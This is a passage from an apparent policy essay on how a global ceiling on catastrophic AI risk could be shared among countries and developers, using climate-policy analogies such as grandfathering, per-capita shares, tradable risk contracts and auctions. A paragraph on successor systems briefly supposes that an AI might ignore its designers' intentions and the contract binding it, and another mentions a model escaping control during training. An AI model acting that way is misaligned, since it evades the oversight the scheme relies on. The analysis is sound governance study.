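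Luc Bovens argues that past emitters have a claim of their own, whatever it would cost them to change. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, adapts John Locke's theory of how people come to own land. The argument has four steps:

1. Before industry, nobody owned the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, and people made little use of it.
2. Early industrial countries put some of it to productive use, without waste, and left "enough and as good" for everyone else.
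3. Productive use under those conditions creates a claim to continue, just as working unowned land does.
4. When further growth would harm others, the commons closes to new users, but the earlier claims still carry weight.

Bovens compares this to a lake where people gradually add boats until it is full. It seems reasonable to license the existing boats and make newcomers buy a permit from someone who already has one. Similarly, the EU considers how much each country's economy depends on fishing when it sets quotas.

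Knight objects to the third step. A right to claim unowned resources is attractive because everyone has it equally, but people born after everything has been claimed have nothing left to claim. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, also rejects first come, first served, but argues that coal and oil became resources only through the inventiveness of particular societies. Those societies would then have a claim to use what they helped create.

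Bovens also limits claims based on past emissions. If Americans had emitted 100 times as much per person as Indians when the commons should have closed, fixing that ratio forever would be "bordering on moral madness". A country that cannot industrialise stays poor, whereas someone who cannot put a boat on the lake can find another hobby. The original claims must therefore shrink over time. Emissions after the point of harm create no claim, and Bovens thinks they give rich countries a duty to help others pay for the damage.

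The second step fails for AI because catastrophic risk has no harmless first portion. The smoke from the first steam engine harmed nobody, because the atmosphere could absorb it. But even a 1 in a million chance of killing a million people amounts to one expected death, and most of the people exposed have not agreed to it. A defender could reply that risk below the ceiling is tolerable and so leaves enough for others. But if the Delphi panel is right, the world is already far above 1 in 1,000. On Bovens's terms, most of the present risk would then have arisen after the commons should have closed.

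Kamminga's version could support a developer's claim to the models it has built, but not a claim to endanger other people with them, because that danger is a by-product that nobody needs a right to produce.

### The price of an agreement

Many people who consider grandfathering unfair would still accept it to get a deal, because an unfair agreement that prevents a catastrophe is better than none. A ceiling is useless unless the parties that produce most of the risk join, and they may refuse if they have to give up too much. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental policies, finds that the rule can be the only workable one but can also harm the resource it is supposed to protect.

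Bovens compares such concessions to bargaining with the Mafia. Knight adds that a victim may be right to pay protection money, but that this does not make the extortion legitimate. The argument also justifies only the smallest share that would secure a bloc's agreement. In the example, Bloc A and Bloc B produce 90% of the risk, so both must join. But if Bloc A would settle for a share of 4 in 10,000, the need for its agreement is no reason to offer it 6. Only Bloc A knows its lowest acceptable share, so it has a strong incentive to hold out for more.

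The philosopher Simon Caney, whom Kamminga quotes, makes two moral objections to grandfathering. The first is that grandfathering would lock poor countries into poverty by giving them the fewest emissions. This applies less directly to AI, because a country can use a system that another country took the risk of building. Still, the rest of the world would have 78% of the population and 10% of the permitted risk, and it would depend on the other blocs to sell it their systems on fair terms. Caney's second objection is that grandfathering rewards people for causing the problem. This objection is at least as serious for AI, where some of the risk comes from carelessness.

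Grandfathering also faces a legal objection. *National 'fair shares' in reducing greenhouse gas emissions* (Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues, 2021) compared the justifications in 168 national climate pledges with the principles of international environmental law. These include equity, sustainable development and "common but differentiated responsibilities", the idea that all states must act but some must do more. The paper excluded grandfathering from its calculation of fair national targets because it concluded that these principles do not support it. It found that developed countries' emissions would have to be below zero by 2030 for the targets to be fair and together meet the Paris Agreement's temperature goal.

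Rajamani and colleagues acknowledge that some of these principles are not binding and leave room for interpretation. *Common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities* notes that climate treaties have never listed the criteria for a fair share. Negotiators have cited historic and current emissions as a measure of a country's responsibility, which points towards a smaller share for countries that have emitted more.

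The legal case against grandfathering is weaker for AI risk than for emissions, because several of the principles behind it come from environmental law. The duties to prevent harm and take precautions apply more widely, but Rajamani and colleagues use them mainly to argue that the shares must add up to a safe total. For AI, these duties would likewise support a low limit without determining how to divide it.

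### Historical responsibility

The opposite of grandfathering gives a smaller share of what remains to those who have emitted more. Suppose two countries with equal populations share a total carbon budget of 100 units. One has already used 40 and the other 10, so 50 remain. If both are to end up with the same total, the first may emit another 10 and the second another 40. Grandfathering would instead divide the remainder in proportion to past use, giving the first 40 and the second 10.

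Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, finds that even people who support equal emissions per person disagree about how to treat past emissions. Some ignore them, others give past high emitters less, and a third group gives past high emitters more for a while to ease the transition. Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, argued that making polluters pay has considerable appeal but cannot fully explain who should bear the burden. A common difficulty is that many of the people who caused past emissions are dead, and Knight considers it unjust to base people's entitlements on what their ancestors did. This matters much less for AI, because most of the responsible companies and their founders are still around.

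A greater difficulty for AI is that past risk may not use up any of the limit, unlike the first country's 40 units of carbon. If Bloc A ran a risk of 5 in 10,000 over the past decade and no catastrophe occurred, the full ceiling of 10 in 10,000 is still available for the next decade.

Some past risk-taking has lasting consequences. A model whose weights a developer has released may remain dangerous for years, but the budget already counts that danger as present or future risk. Reducing the developer's share because of the release would count the same danger against it twice. A developer that gained a lead by skipping safety tests also keeps that lead, and its rivals may still be neglecting safety to catch up. The case for historical responsibility is stronger here, because the developer gained from exposing everyone else to danger. But assessors would have to determine how much of the lead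 came from recklessness and how much from better engineering.

People can also deserve blame for a risk that did no harm. Courts punish drunk drivers who get home safely. A treaty could likewise fine developers for risks they knew were unreasonable, without treating those risks as a debt that reduces future shares.

### How the rule rewards recklessness

Countries with high carbon emissions usually have high output too, so those that receive large shares have at least been producing something with their emissions. AI risk is less closely tied to output. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, but the careful developer poses a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the careless one poses a risk of 4 in 10,000. If a ceiling requires them to halve their combined risk to 2.5 in 10,000, grandfathering, which sets shares in proportion to existing risk, allows the careful developer 0.5 in 10,000 and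 the careless one 2 in 10,000.

The careless developer could comply by copying its rival's safeguards. If that reduced its risk to 1 in 10,000, it would be 1 in 10,000 below its limit. The careful developer already uses those safeguards, so it may have to give up some of its model's abilities to reach 0.5 in 10,000. It would have done better to delay its safeguards until the limits were set. *Grandfathering*, the review of environmental policies, likewise reports that this rule removes the incentive to cut pollution before regulation arrives.

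A party can even gain a larger share by increasing its risk before the base year. If Bloc A doubles its risk while the others stay the same, the ratio changes from 6:3:1 to 12:3:1. Bloc A's share of the ceiling rises from 6 to 7.5 in 10,000, while Bloc B's falls from 3 to about 1.9 and the rest of the world's from 1 to about 0.6. If all three double their risk, the shares don't change, and everyone has faced twice the danger for no gain. A country that inflates its carbon emissions must pay for the fuel, but a developer can raise its risk and save money by doing fewer tests.

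Grandfathering would also distort the risk estimates. Governments normally want assessors to find their own systems safe, but in the base year each government would benefit from a finding that its systems were dangerous, because it would then receive a larger share. Once the shares were fixed, it would again want its systems to be found safe.

### Choosing a base year for AI

Negotiators can prevent some of this by choosing a year that has already passed, as they did with 1990. A base year for carbon can stay roughly representative for some time, but AI changes much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. At that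 pace, it grows about tenfold in a year, and would grow about ten millionfold over seven years, the gap between Kyoto's base year and its signing.

Task length does not measure risk, and growth that affected every party equally would cancel out of the formula. But the parties' relative risks can change quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that risk is proportional to task length and one developer is a year behind another. In the base year, their risks are in a ratio of 10 to 1, so they receive 91% and 9% of the permitted risk. If the second developer catches up a year later, the two pose equal risks but their shares still differ tenfold.

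Any single year can also be unrepresentative. Knight gives the example of a cold country that emits unusually little in a warm year and then receives too small an allowance for normal winters. An AI developer could be between two major models in the base year. The usual remedy is to average several years, but this does little if risk grows tenfold annually, because the last of five years then makes up 90% of the total. Averaging each year's percentage shares instead would give all the years equal weight, including those in which AI posed hardly any catastrophic risk.

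Updating the base year regularly would keep the shares current, but every update would reward whoever had recently taken the most risk. A fixed past year avoids that incentive, but only if assessors can work out afterwards how dangerous each party was. Even current evidence is hard to share. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors extensive access but redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR and Anthropic researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Under grandfathering, each party's share would depend on its rivals' baselines, which it would have to accept largely on trust.

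The parties could avoid the worst incentives by grandfathering activity instead of risk. For example, they could divide the ceiling according to how much computing power each party used to train AI in a past year. A careful developer and a careless one that had used the same amount would receive the same share, so the careful one would have room to grow and the careless one would have to improve. This method would still respect past investment, which is the most defensible part of Bovens's argument. But it would favour whoever was ahead in the chosen year, so it should expire quickly. A transition of ten or twenty years may suit power stations, but the leading AI developers could change within two years.

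## Equal shares per person

The main rival to grandfathering ignores who produces the risk and counts people instead. If state i has population pᵢ, the world has population P and the ceiling is C, the state's equal per-capita share is

sᵢ = C × pᵢ / P

In the three-bloc example, a ceiling of 10 in 10,000 gives about 0.4 to Bloc A, 1.7 to Bloc B and 7.8 to the rest of the world. The rule has two practical advantages over grandfathering. Governments can count people far more reliably than anyone can estimate catastrophic risk, and no party can increase its share by being reckless before a base year. Assessors would still need risk estimates to check whether each state had stayed within its share.

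### The rule in climate policy

Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, made an influential early case for equal shares in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). An American research institute had ranked India and China among the countries most responsible for warming. Agarwal and Narain replied that oceans and forests absorb much of what people emit, and that everyone has an equal claim to this capacity. If it were divided by population, India's share would cover its emissions, but industrial countries would emit far more than their shares. They also objected to treating methane from a poor farmer's rice field like carbon dioxide from a rich commuter's car.

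The Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, took up the same cause. In one submission, it described the dispute as a choice between rights based on income and equal rights per person, and complained that damage estimates in US dollars undercounted harm to people in poor countries. The institute became known for Contraction and Convergence, a compromise that moves gradually from existing emissions to equal allowances per person. The version in a Climate Action Network report reaches equal allowances by 2050.

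The compromise eventually makes annual allowances equal, but total allowances over the period remain unequal. Suppose two countries emit 10 and 2 tonnes per person a year, and both move in a straight line to 1 tonne over 40 years. Each person in the first country may emit 220 tonnes over the period, compared with 60 in the second.

In 2009 the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the German government, proposed dividing a global emissions budget up to 2050 among states by population. It argued in *Taking stock before Copenhagen* that each person should have the same emission rights. According to Inter Press Service's *CLIMATE CHANGE* (2009), this came to 110 tonnes per person over four decades, or less than 3 tonnes a year. Someone who emitted 11 tonnes a year would use up that share in ten years. Countries that ran out could buy allowances from countries with some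 to spare.

Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, turned the choice between grandfathering and equal shares into a sliding scale. If country j produces a fraction fⱼ/F of the world's emissions and has a fraction pⱼ/P of its population, its share of the budget is

sⱼ = (1 − w) × fⱼ/F + w × pⱼ/P

A w of 0 gives grandfathering, a w of 1 gives equal shares per person, and a w of 0.5 gives an even blend of the two. The shares always add up to the whole budget. As w rises, countries that emit more per person than the world average get smaller shares, and those that emit less get larger ones.

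Raupach and colleagues then calculated how fast each region would have to cut its emissions for an even chance of staying below 2 °C, before any trade in allowances. The world needed cuts that eventually reached 5.5% a year. Equal shares required cuts of more than 15% a year in North America and only 1.4% in Africa. With the even blend, North America's rate was about 30% higher than under grandfathering, while Africa's was about 70% lower. They concluded that a blend was the most viable option.

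The blend is appealing partly because, at w = 0.5, every country gets at least half of what it would get under whichever rule it prefers. But there is no principled reason to choose 0.5, so countries would mostly argue about w instead of about which rule to use.

### What the courts have said

The choice of rule can decide whether a rich country has any budget left. Bluwstein (2026) reports that Switzerland has almost exhausted its carbon budget if the world divides emissions per person, and that its budget is already negative on a "fair-share" basis. Even cutting emissions to zero overnight would not satisfy a negative budget, and Bluwstein argues that no state could withstand the "emergency brake" it implies. According to Verfassungsblog's *Quantifying Fair Share Carbon Budgets* (2025), the European Union's independent advisory body found that the EU had already used up its fair share under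 many of the principles it considered.

An association of older Swiss women took their government to the European Court of Human Rights over its climate policy (*Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland*, 2024). The association estimated that an equal per-capita share of the carbon dioxide the world could emit from 2020, with a 67% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, would give Switzerland 0.44 billion tonnes. Under the government's targets, the country would use that up by about 2034. The government answered that there was no established method for calculating a national carbon budget.

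The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had failed to quantify its emissions limits "through a carbon budget or otherwise". But the judges did not adopt the association's figure or require equal shares per person. They left the method largely to the state, while noting that international climate law requires states to act on the basis of equity and according to their capabilities. The Swiss government responded in August 2024 that it already met the judgment's requirements. The association disagreed in a submission published by humanrights.ch (2025).

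The International Court of Justice also gave no formula in its advisory opinion of July 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the opinion requires parties to the Paris Agreement to act with due diligence, in line with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* describes that principle as a guide to interpreting the law. A judge could use it to reject a rich country's very weak target, but not to derive a share of 0.4 or 1.7.

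According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, the Paris Agreement lets each state decide what is fair because earlier attempts to impose shares of a budget on states had failed. A ceiling on AI risk could not work that way, because if each of the three blocs chose a generous share for itself, the shares would add up to more than the ceiling.

### Equal claims and their critics

The moral argument for equal emissions per person starts from the fact that nobody made the atmosphere. According to Brot für die Welt, a German church charity, the WBGU reasons that the atmosphere is a common good that everyone has the same right to use. If nobody has a better claim than anyone else, equal division is the default, and anyone who wants more has to justify it. Each state then holds its citizens' shares on their behalf.

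Critics of equal shares note that people in cold or sparsely populated countries need more energy for heating and transport, and that a tonne of emissions does more good for a family without electricity than for one with two cars. Simon Caney argues in *Just Emissions* that emissions have no value in themselves, because people value warmth, food and travel, which they can sometimes get without emitting. He concludes that a fair division should consider what people have overall instead of equalising emissions alone. *Equality, justice and feasibility*, an ethical analysis of the WBGU's plan, finds the principle of equality much more complex than it first appears.

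Some schemes try to account for need directly. Greenhouse Development Rights, which the Climate Action Network's report also compares, bases a country's duty to cut emissions on its past emissions and its income, but counts only those of people above a development threshold. A rich minority in a poor country would therefore add to that country's duty. Such schemes reflect need more accurately than equal shares do, but equal shares give negotiators less to dispute, because every government can find some special need of its own.

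Population is also an odd basis for a national entitlement, because a country could gain by growing if shares followed population year by year. The WBGU avoided this by using a fixed population figure. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist quoted in Inside Climate News' *German Climate Council Proposes ‘Budget Approach’ to Global Emissions*, accepted that people in fast-growing countries would then get less each, as they do with land. The choice of date matters little in practice. Raupach and colleagues got similar results with the population of 2013 and with a forecast for when the world reaches nine billion people. The date would matter even less for an AI budget lasting ten years.

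The more serious difficulty is that governments may not pass the share on to their citizens. In a country that averages 3 tonnes per person, the richest tenth might emit 21 tonnes each and everyone else 1 tonne. Its government could defend the national share in the name of the poor and then let the rich use it, or sell part of it and keep the money. Paying individuals directly would help, but few negotiators would accept outside control over how their governments treat their own people.

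### An equal right to endanger everyone

It is unclear what people would get from an equal division of an AI risk budget. Each share is permission to expose everyone else to a chance of catastrophe, which hardly anyone wants for its own sake, whereas a share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions lets people do something useful, such as cook or run a factory. An equal division might give people an equal right to impose risk, an equal claim to the benefits of taking it, or an equal say over how much risk there should be.

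George Fletcher, an American legal theorist, argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that whether it is fair to impose a risk on others, and whether an injured person has a claim to compensation, depends on whether the risk is reciprocal. Two careful drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, so neither has wronged the other just by driving. But if a plane crashes into a house, the pilot should, in his view, compensate the owner, who never exposed the pilot to comparable danger.

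Equal shares would permit each person to impose the same risk on others, but the risks people actually imposed would be unequal. With a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 and 8.1 billion people, each person may impose a risk of about 1.2 in 10 trillion on the others. An AI system can't be divided into parts that small, so a developer whose system carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 would need the shares of 810 million people. The developer would then endanger everyone, while most of those people would endanger nobody. Reciprocity also places no limit on the total risk, because people could all endanger one another ten times as much and still impose equal risks.

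The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more demanding test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He holds that everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others, but he allows exceptions for fair exchanges of risk, since nobody could drive or run a business if that right were absolute. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, a pedestrian who never drives may still benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

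If we assume that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the ceiling would add about 1 in 10,000 to each person's yearly risk of death. That is roughly two-thirds of the average risk from road traffic, which kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Most people benefit a lot from roads. Under Hansson's test, a farmer in a country without AI developers would have to benefit a lot from AI too, through better medicine, higher income or something else of value. An equal permission to build dangerous systems would not give the farmer that benefit, and an equal share of the profits would not either if it was worth less than the added risk.

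An equal say for each person concerns the size of the total risk budget. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses why the informed consent doctors must get from patients is hard to extend to a whole population. If every person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project. Without individual vetoes, the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", as Hansson writes in a passage Häggström quotes. Häggström concludes that AI companies still need collective democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue.

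Voters would probably disagree by large factors about how much risk to accept. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of human extinction in return for the benefits of AI, including protection from other dangers. That is 20 times the 0.1% ceiling in the three-bloc example. The result would therefore depend heavily on the voting rule. If nine people would accept 0.1% and the tenth would accept 2%, the average is 0.29% but the median is 0.1%.

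Citizens can vote on how safe nuclear reactors must be, and they can all benefit from the electricity, but nobody thinks that each citizen has a right to run a small part of a reactor. For AI, too, the claims to a fair benefit and to a say over the total risk allowed are much stronger than the claim to an equal quantity of permitted risk. Per-capita shares are most useful for securing the first two claims.

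### Equal and blended shares in the three-bloc example

The table compares grandfathering, equal shares and an even blend of the two.

| Bloc | Grandfathering | Equal per person | Even blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Rest of the world | 1 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

*All figures are in 10,000.*

Suppose the world's present risk equals the ceiling of 10 in 10,000. Equal shares would require Bloc A to cut its risk by 93% and Bloc B by 42%, while the rest of the world could let its risk grow nearly eightfold. The blend would require Bloc A to cut its risk by 46% and Bloc B by 21%. Each increase of 0.1 in w would reduce Bloc A's share by about 0.56 in 10,000, which is more than its whole share under the equal rule.

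Most countries in the third group have no developer of leading AI systems, so they could not use such a share soon. If they kept their risk at 1 in 10,000 and nobody traded, the world's total risk would be 3.2 in 10,000 under equal shares, 6.6 under the blend, and the full 10 under grandfathering. Without trade, equal shares would be the safest of the three rules because most of the permitted risk would go to countries that would not use it.

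Trade would reverse that. The rest of the world could sell risk allowances of 5.6 in 10,000 to Bloc A and 1.3 in 10,000 to Bloc B, which would bring the blocs back to 6, 3 and 1. The world would be as dangerous as under grandfathering, but Blocs A and B would have paid for the risk they were already producing.

### Tradable risk contracts

The 2016 LessWrong post *Risk Contracts*, which also started the dispute about refilling a budget, proposed a market of this kind for the risk of destroying the world. In the comments, its author suggested giving each person alive in 2016 a risk allowance of 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. With about 7.4 billion people, the total was roughly 7 in a million.

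That limit is so strict that even if everyone on Earth sold their whole allowance to one developer, the developer could not run a single project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the world. But the post's sample contract starts with 5 × 10⁻¹², 5,000 times as much. If each person had that amount, the total risk allowed would be 3.7%. Equal division doesn't determine what the total should be, and when a critic asked where such numbers came from, the author replied that people would choose the budget arbitrarily.

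The contract also requires a seller, before transferring any risk, to subtract from its own budget the probability that the buyer will break the rules. A breach counts as if the world had been destroyed. Applied literally, this requirement would stop almost all trade. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that Bloc A would cheat, the rest of the world would have to subtract 10 in 10,000, which is more than its entire share.

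A milder version would deduct from the seller's share only the expected added risk of a breach, on top of the amount sold. If a buyer has a 1 in 10 chance of cheating, and cheating would add a risk of 20 in 10,000, the extra deduction is 2 in 10,000. A sale of 5 would then use up 7 of the seller's 7.8. Buyers would have a good reason to accept inspections, because a trustworthy buyer could buy more risk from the same seller. But a seller that wants the money has a reason to overrate the buyer's honesty, so someone else would have to estimate the chance of cheating.

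Anyone who builds an intelligent agent must give it part of their budget, and the agent must do the same for any successor it builds. If the original budget is 1 in 10,000 and each AI system passes on half of what it has, the tenth successor gets about 1 in 10 million. The post assumes that each unit of safety work cuts a successor's risk by a constant factor, such as a half. The first successor then needs one unit of work, the second two and the tenth ten, for a total of 55 units across all ten. If each system instead built two successors and divided the half between them, a tenth-generation system would get about a millionth of the original budget.

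This would stop a developer from escaping its limit by having one AI system build the next. It also makes safety more demanding with every generation, which is sensible if errors can accumulate along the chain. But this only works if the AI honours the contract, and an AI that ignores its designers' intentions is one of the main dangers the budget is meant to limit. The discount covers this in principle, because whoever builds a system must account in advance for the chance that it will not comply, but assessors still have to estimate that chance, which was their original problem.

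### Who would gain from trade

If developers paid $100 billion for each 1 in 10,000 of permitted risk, the rest of the world would earn about $680 billion by selling its unused 6.8 in 10,000, or a little over $100 per person for the whole decade. Developers in Blocs A and B would avoid deep cuts, but everyone would live with a risk of 10 in 10,000 instead of 3.2.

Whether that price is fair depends mainly on the harm that the ceiling covers. If a catastrophe would kill all 8.1 billion people, a 1 in 10,000 risk means 810,000 expected deaths, and $100 billion works out to about $123,000 per death. US regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the same risk means 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion per death. A treaty that covers both kinds of event under one ceiling would charge the same price for permission to risk either.

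Poor sellers would also accept lower prices. Someone who lives on a few dollars a day may reasonably take $100 for a risk that a richer person would refuse at that price, although both would lose their lives if the catastrophe happened. The Global Commons Institute's complaint about dollar valuations is similar. The sellers' poverty is a reason to set a minimum price, so that buyers cannot exploit it.

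Competition among sellers would push the price down further, because a seller receives the whole payment but bears only part of the harm. A country with 1% of the world's people would suffer about 1% of the deaths in a global catastrophe, so it could gain by selling for far less than the value of the total harm. Other countries would face the extra danger without being paid. Selling jointly would reduce this problem, as long as no member could make a better deal alone.

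For the same reason, a sale does not amount to consent. A person who sells a kidney takes the risk personally, whereas a government that sells permitted AI risk exposes its own citizens, the buyer's citizens and everyone else. Defenders of trade can answer that all the parties agreed to the ceiling, so they consented to a total risk of 10 in 10,000 whoever produces it. This answer is good if governments set the ceiling expecting developers to use all of it, but poor if they saw it as the most they could tolerate and expected the actual risk to be lower.

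### Auctions and claims of need

An international body could instead auction the whole budget and divide the proceeds equally among the world's people. This would respect everyone's equal claim to the benefits without implying that each person has a right to endanger the rest. It would also stop small countries from undercutting one another, since the body could set a minimum price based on the harm to everyone. A 1 in 10,000 risk means 810,000 expected deaths, so if each life is valued at $10 million, the minimum price for that much risk would be about $8 trillion. If no developer would pay that, as is likely, the risk is not worth taking on those terms.

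An auction would give the budget to the highest bidder, whose project may not do the most good. Suppose one project would use AI to develop treatments for diseases of the poor, and another would automate advertising. If both carry the same risk, the medical project has the stronger claim based on need and benefit, but the advertisers may well bid more. A committee could instead rank projects by benefit per unit of risk. A project with a benefit of 60 and a risk of 0.5 offers 120 per unit of risk, so it would rank above one with a benefit of 100 and a risk of 2, which offers 50.

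Allocating risk by expected benefit may be the most defensible way to decide which risks to take, since Hansson's test depends on what people gain from them, but it works badly as a basis for national shares. A developer could justify the risk of a general-purpose model by its use in hospitals while earning its income from advertisers. Estimates of benefit would also come largely from the people seeking permission. A treaty could more easily apply the test in addition to the shares, by refusing permission for any project whose expected benefits to the people it endangers are too small.

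### Measuring very small shares

Critics of *Risk Contracts* doubted that anyone could measure a probability as small as one in a trillion, especially when the danger came from conflict. The author replied that an upper bound is enough. Engineers who know how much each safeguard reduces the chance of failure can work out how many they need, as rocket designers do when they duplicate electronic components. Another commenter pointed to Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that collapsed in 1998 even though its models had shown low risk. Such models can also lead people to take risks that the models leave out.

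An assessor can estimate the risk from a buyer's activity and calculate how many shares it requires, without measuring a risk as small as one person's share. Measurement is a problem for small states that want to use their own shares. Iceland, with about 0.4 million people, would have a risk limit of roughly 1 in 20 million over ten years. No assessor could show that an advanced AI project met that limit, so in practice Iceland could only sell its shares or leave them unused.

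Trade would not correct bad estimates either. *Secondary Risk Markets* explains that car insurance usually works because accidents are frequent enough that an insurer with poor estimates soon loses money and raises its prices, and small enough that it can survive the loss. Catastrophes are too rare and too large for a market to correct itself this way. A buyer that understated its risk a hundredfold would need only a hundredth as many shares, and would probably prosper for years before anything revealed the mistake.

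### Whether to sell unused shares at all

Kyoto's surplus allowances, known as "hot air", raised a similar problem. Eurozine's *From carbon insolvency to climate dividends* supports trade under the WBGU's plan but would tie sales to concrete plans for climate protection, so that low-emission countries do not merely sell their surplus. The seller would use the money to build a clean economy and would need fewer allowances later. An AI treaty could require sellers to spend the income on defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. That would offset some of the added danger, but a country with no AI developer has little risk of its own to reduce, so almost all the allowances it sold would still be surplus.

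The case for selling is also weaker than it is for carbon. A poor country that sells an emission allowance gives up something it could have used for power stations or roads. A country that declines to sell permitted AI risk gives up only money, which the parties can provide in other ways. They could charge developers for the risk they produce and distribute the income equally. At $100 billion per 1 in 10,000 of risk, the untraded total of 3.2 in 10,000 would raise about $320 billion, or $39 per person worldwide. The rest of the world would earn less than it would from selling its shares, but everyone would face about a third as much risk.

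Countries might still want to keep their unused shares in case they develop advanced AI later. That is a fair reason to reserve part of the budget for newcomers, which can be done without letting present developers use that part in the meantime.

If each person could choose to sell or cancel their shares, equal shares would also give people some say over the total. Suppose developers want to buy every share, and 60% of the world's people cancel theirs. The ceiling would then fall from 10 to 4 in 10,000. Each person's decision would count equally, and nobody could raise the total above the agreed limit. But poor people would find it harder to turn down the money, so the result would partly reflect income. An ordinary vote on the ceiling would avoid that.

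A ban on selling shares would be easy to evade if the treaty counted a system's risk against the country where it was trained. A developer from Bloc A could build its data centres in a country with plenty of unused risk, pay that government taxes instead of a purchase price, and train the same system there. Shipowners already register vessels in countries with lenient rules to avoid stricter ones at home. The ban would work only if the treaty counted the risk against the developer's home country, wherever the training took place.

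## From states to developers and systems

A treaty could count a system's risk against the share of the global limit held by its developer's home country, the country where the system is trained, the country where it runs, or the country where a disaster begins.

### Which country answers for a system

Climate negotiators faced a similar choice. Under the UN climate treaties, each country reports the emissions from its own territory. If a country emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide making steel and exports 40% of the steel, this method, called production accounting, counts all 100 tonnes as that country's emissions. Consumption accounting would assign it 60 tonnes and assign the other 40 to the countries that import the steel. China's emissions are lower when measured by consumption, while Switzerland's are much higher.

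Supporters of consumption accounting argue that a rich country should not get credit for cutting emissions if it closed its steelworks and now buys steel abroad. The case for production accounting is mostly practical. A government can measure and regulate what happens on its own territory, whereas tracing the carbon in imports requires detailed trade data from other countries. However, national totals under production accounting exclude the fuel that ships and aircraft burn on international routes.

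The choice matters more for AI, because a single system can involve several countries. Suppose a company based in Country A rents a data centre in Country B, trains a model there and publishes the weights, which people download mostly in Country C. Assessors put the total risk at 8 in 100,000. Of those 8, the model escaping control during training accounts for 2, and misuse of downloaded copies accounts for 6. Copies running in A and B contribute 1 each to the misuse risk, and copies running in C contribute 4. Half of that 4 comes from attackers who live in A and rent servers in C.

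| Basis for the charge | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's home | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Place of training | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Place where the model runs | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Place where the harm starts | 3 | 3 | 2 |

*All figures are in 100,000.*

If Country A were Bloc A from the earlier example, this one model would use up nearly twice the country's equal per-capita share under the home-country rule. The rule does put the burden on the government with the most power over the company, since A can order more tests or forbid publication. However, the company could move its headquarters so that its models no longer count against A's share. A treaty could partly prevent this by counting each model against the country where the company was based during training, but models trained after the move would count against the new country.

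Counting a system's risk against the state where it is trained is easier to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. But that state's government may know little about what the data centres' tenants are building, and a developer could spread one training run over several countries.

Assigning the risk to C, where the model runs, is the closest equivalent to consumption accounting. People in C get most of the benefit, and their government would have a reason to police misuse. If the developer kept the weights and sold access online, its records would show roughly where its customers were. Once it has published the weights, nobody knows how many copies exist or where they run, and C cannot reverse the decision to publish.

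Dividing a risk budget by where harm starts would require forecasting which country's criminals will strike, which is close to guesswork. The place of origin is a natural basis for blame after a disaster, but a budget has to be set in advance.

The most workable rule is probably to count the whole risk forecast at release against the developer's country, as with other published weights, and to count against other countries only the risk they add. If a company in C removed the model's safeguards and raised the risk posed by downloaded copies from 6 to 9, the extra 3 would count against C. Assessors would have to check that A's original forecast had not already included such changes, or the same risk would count against both countries.

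The treaty also needs a rule for the theft of model weights. If spies have a 1 in 20 chance of copying a model's weights, and a stolen copy would carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, theft adds a risk of 5 in 100,000. Counting this against the share of the limit held by the developer's country, before any theft occurs, would give that country a reason to pay for better security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If so, the theft risk counted against a country would fall as more of its rivals joined the treaty.

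Existing laws overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one set of procedures to address both catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. This overlap is manageable because a company can obey two sets of safety rules at once. Under a risk budget, though, two governments could count the same model's risk against the limit twice, or leave it out entirely if each expected the other to count it.

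### Dividing a country's share among developers

A government with a national share must then decide which companies may use it. AI developers compete with one another, unlike NASA's missions to Mars, and would contest the government's decisions.

Equal division is the simplest method, and the AI Futures Project's monthly cap treats its three American companies this way. If Bloc A has a share of 6 in 10,000 and three developers, each gets 2 in 10,000. But if one developer splits into two companies, each of the four companies gets 1.5 in 10,000, and the owners of the split developer control 3 in 10,000. Regulators could count companies under common ownership as one, although investors can make related companies look independent. Equal shares may also be too small to use. If training a leading model carries a risk of 3 in 10,000, none of the three original developers can train one alone. Two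 could pool their shares, but this would concentrate control of advanced AI.

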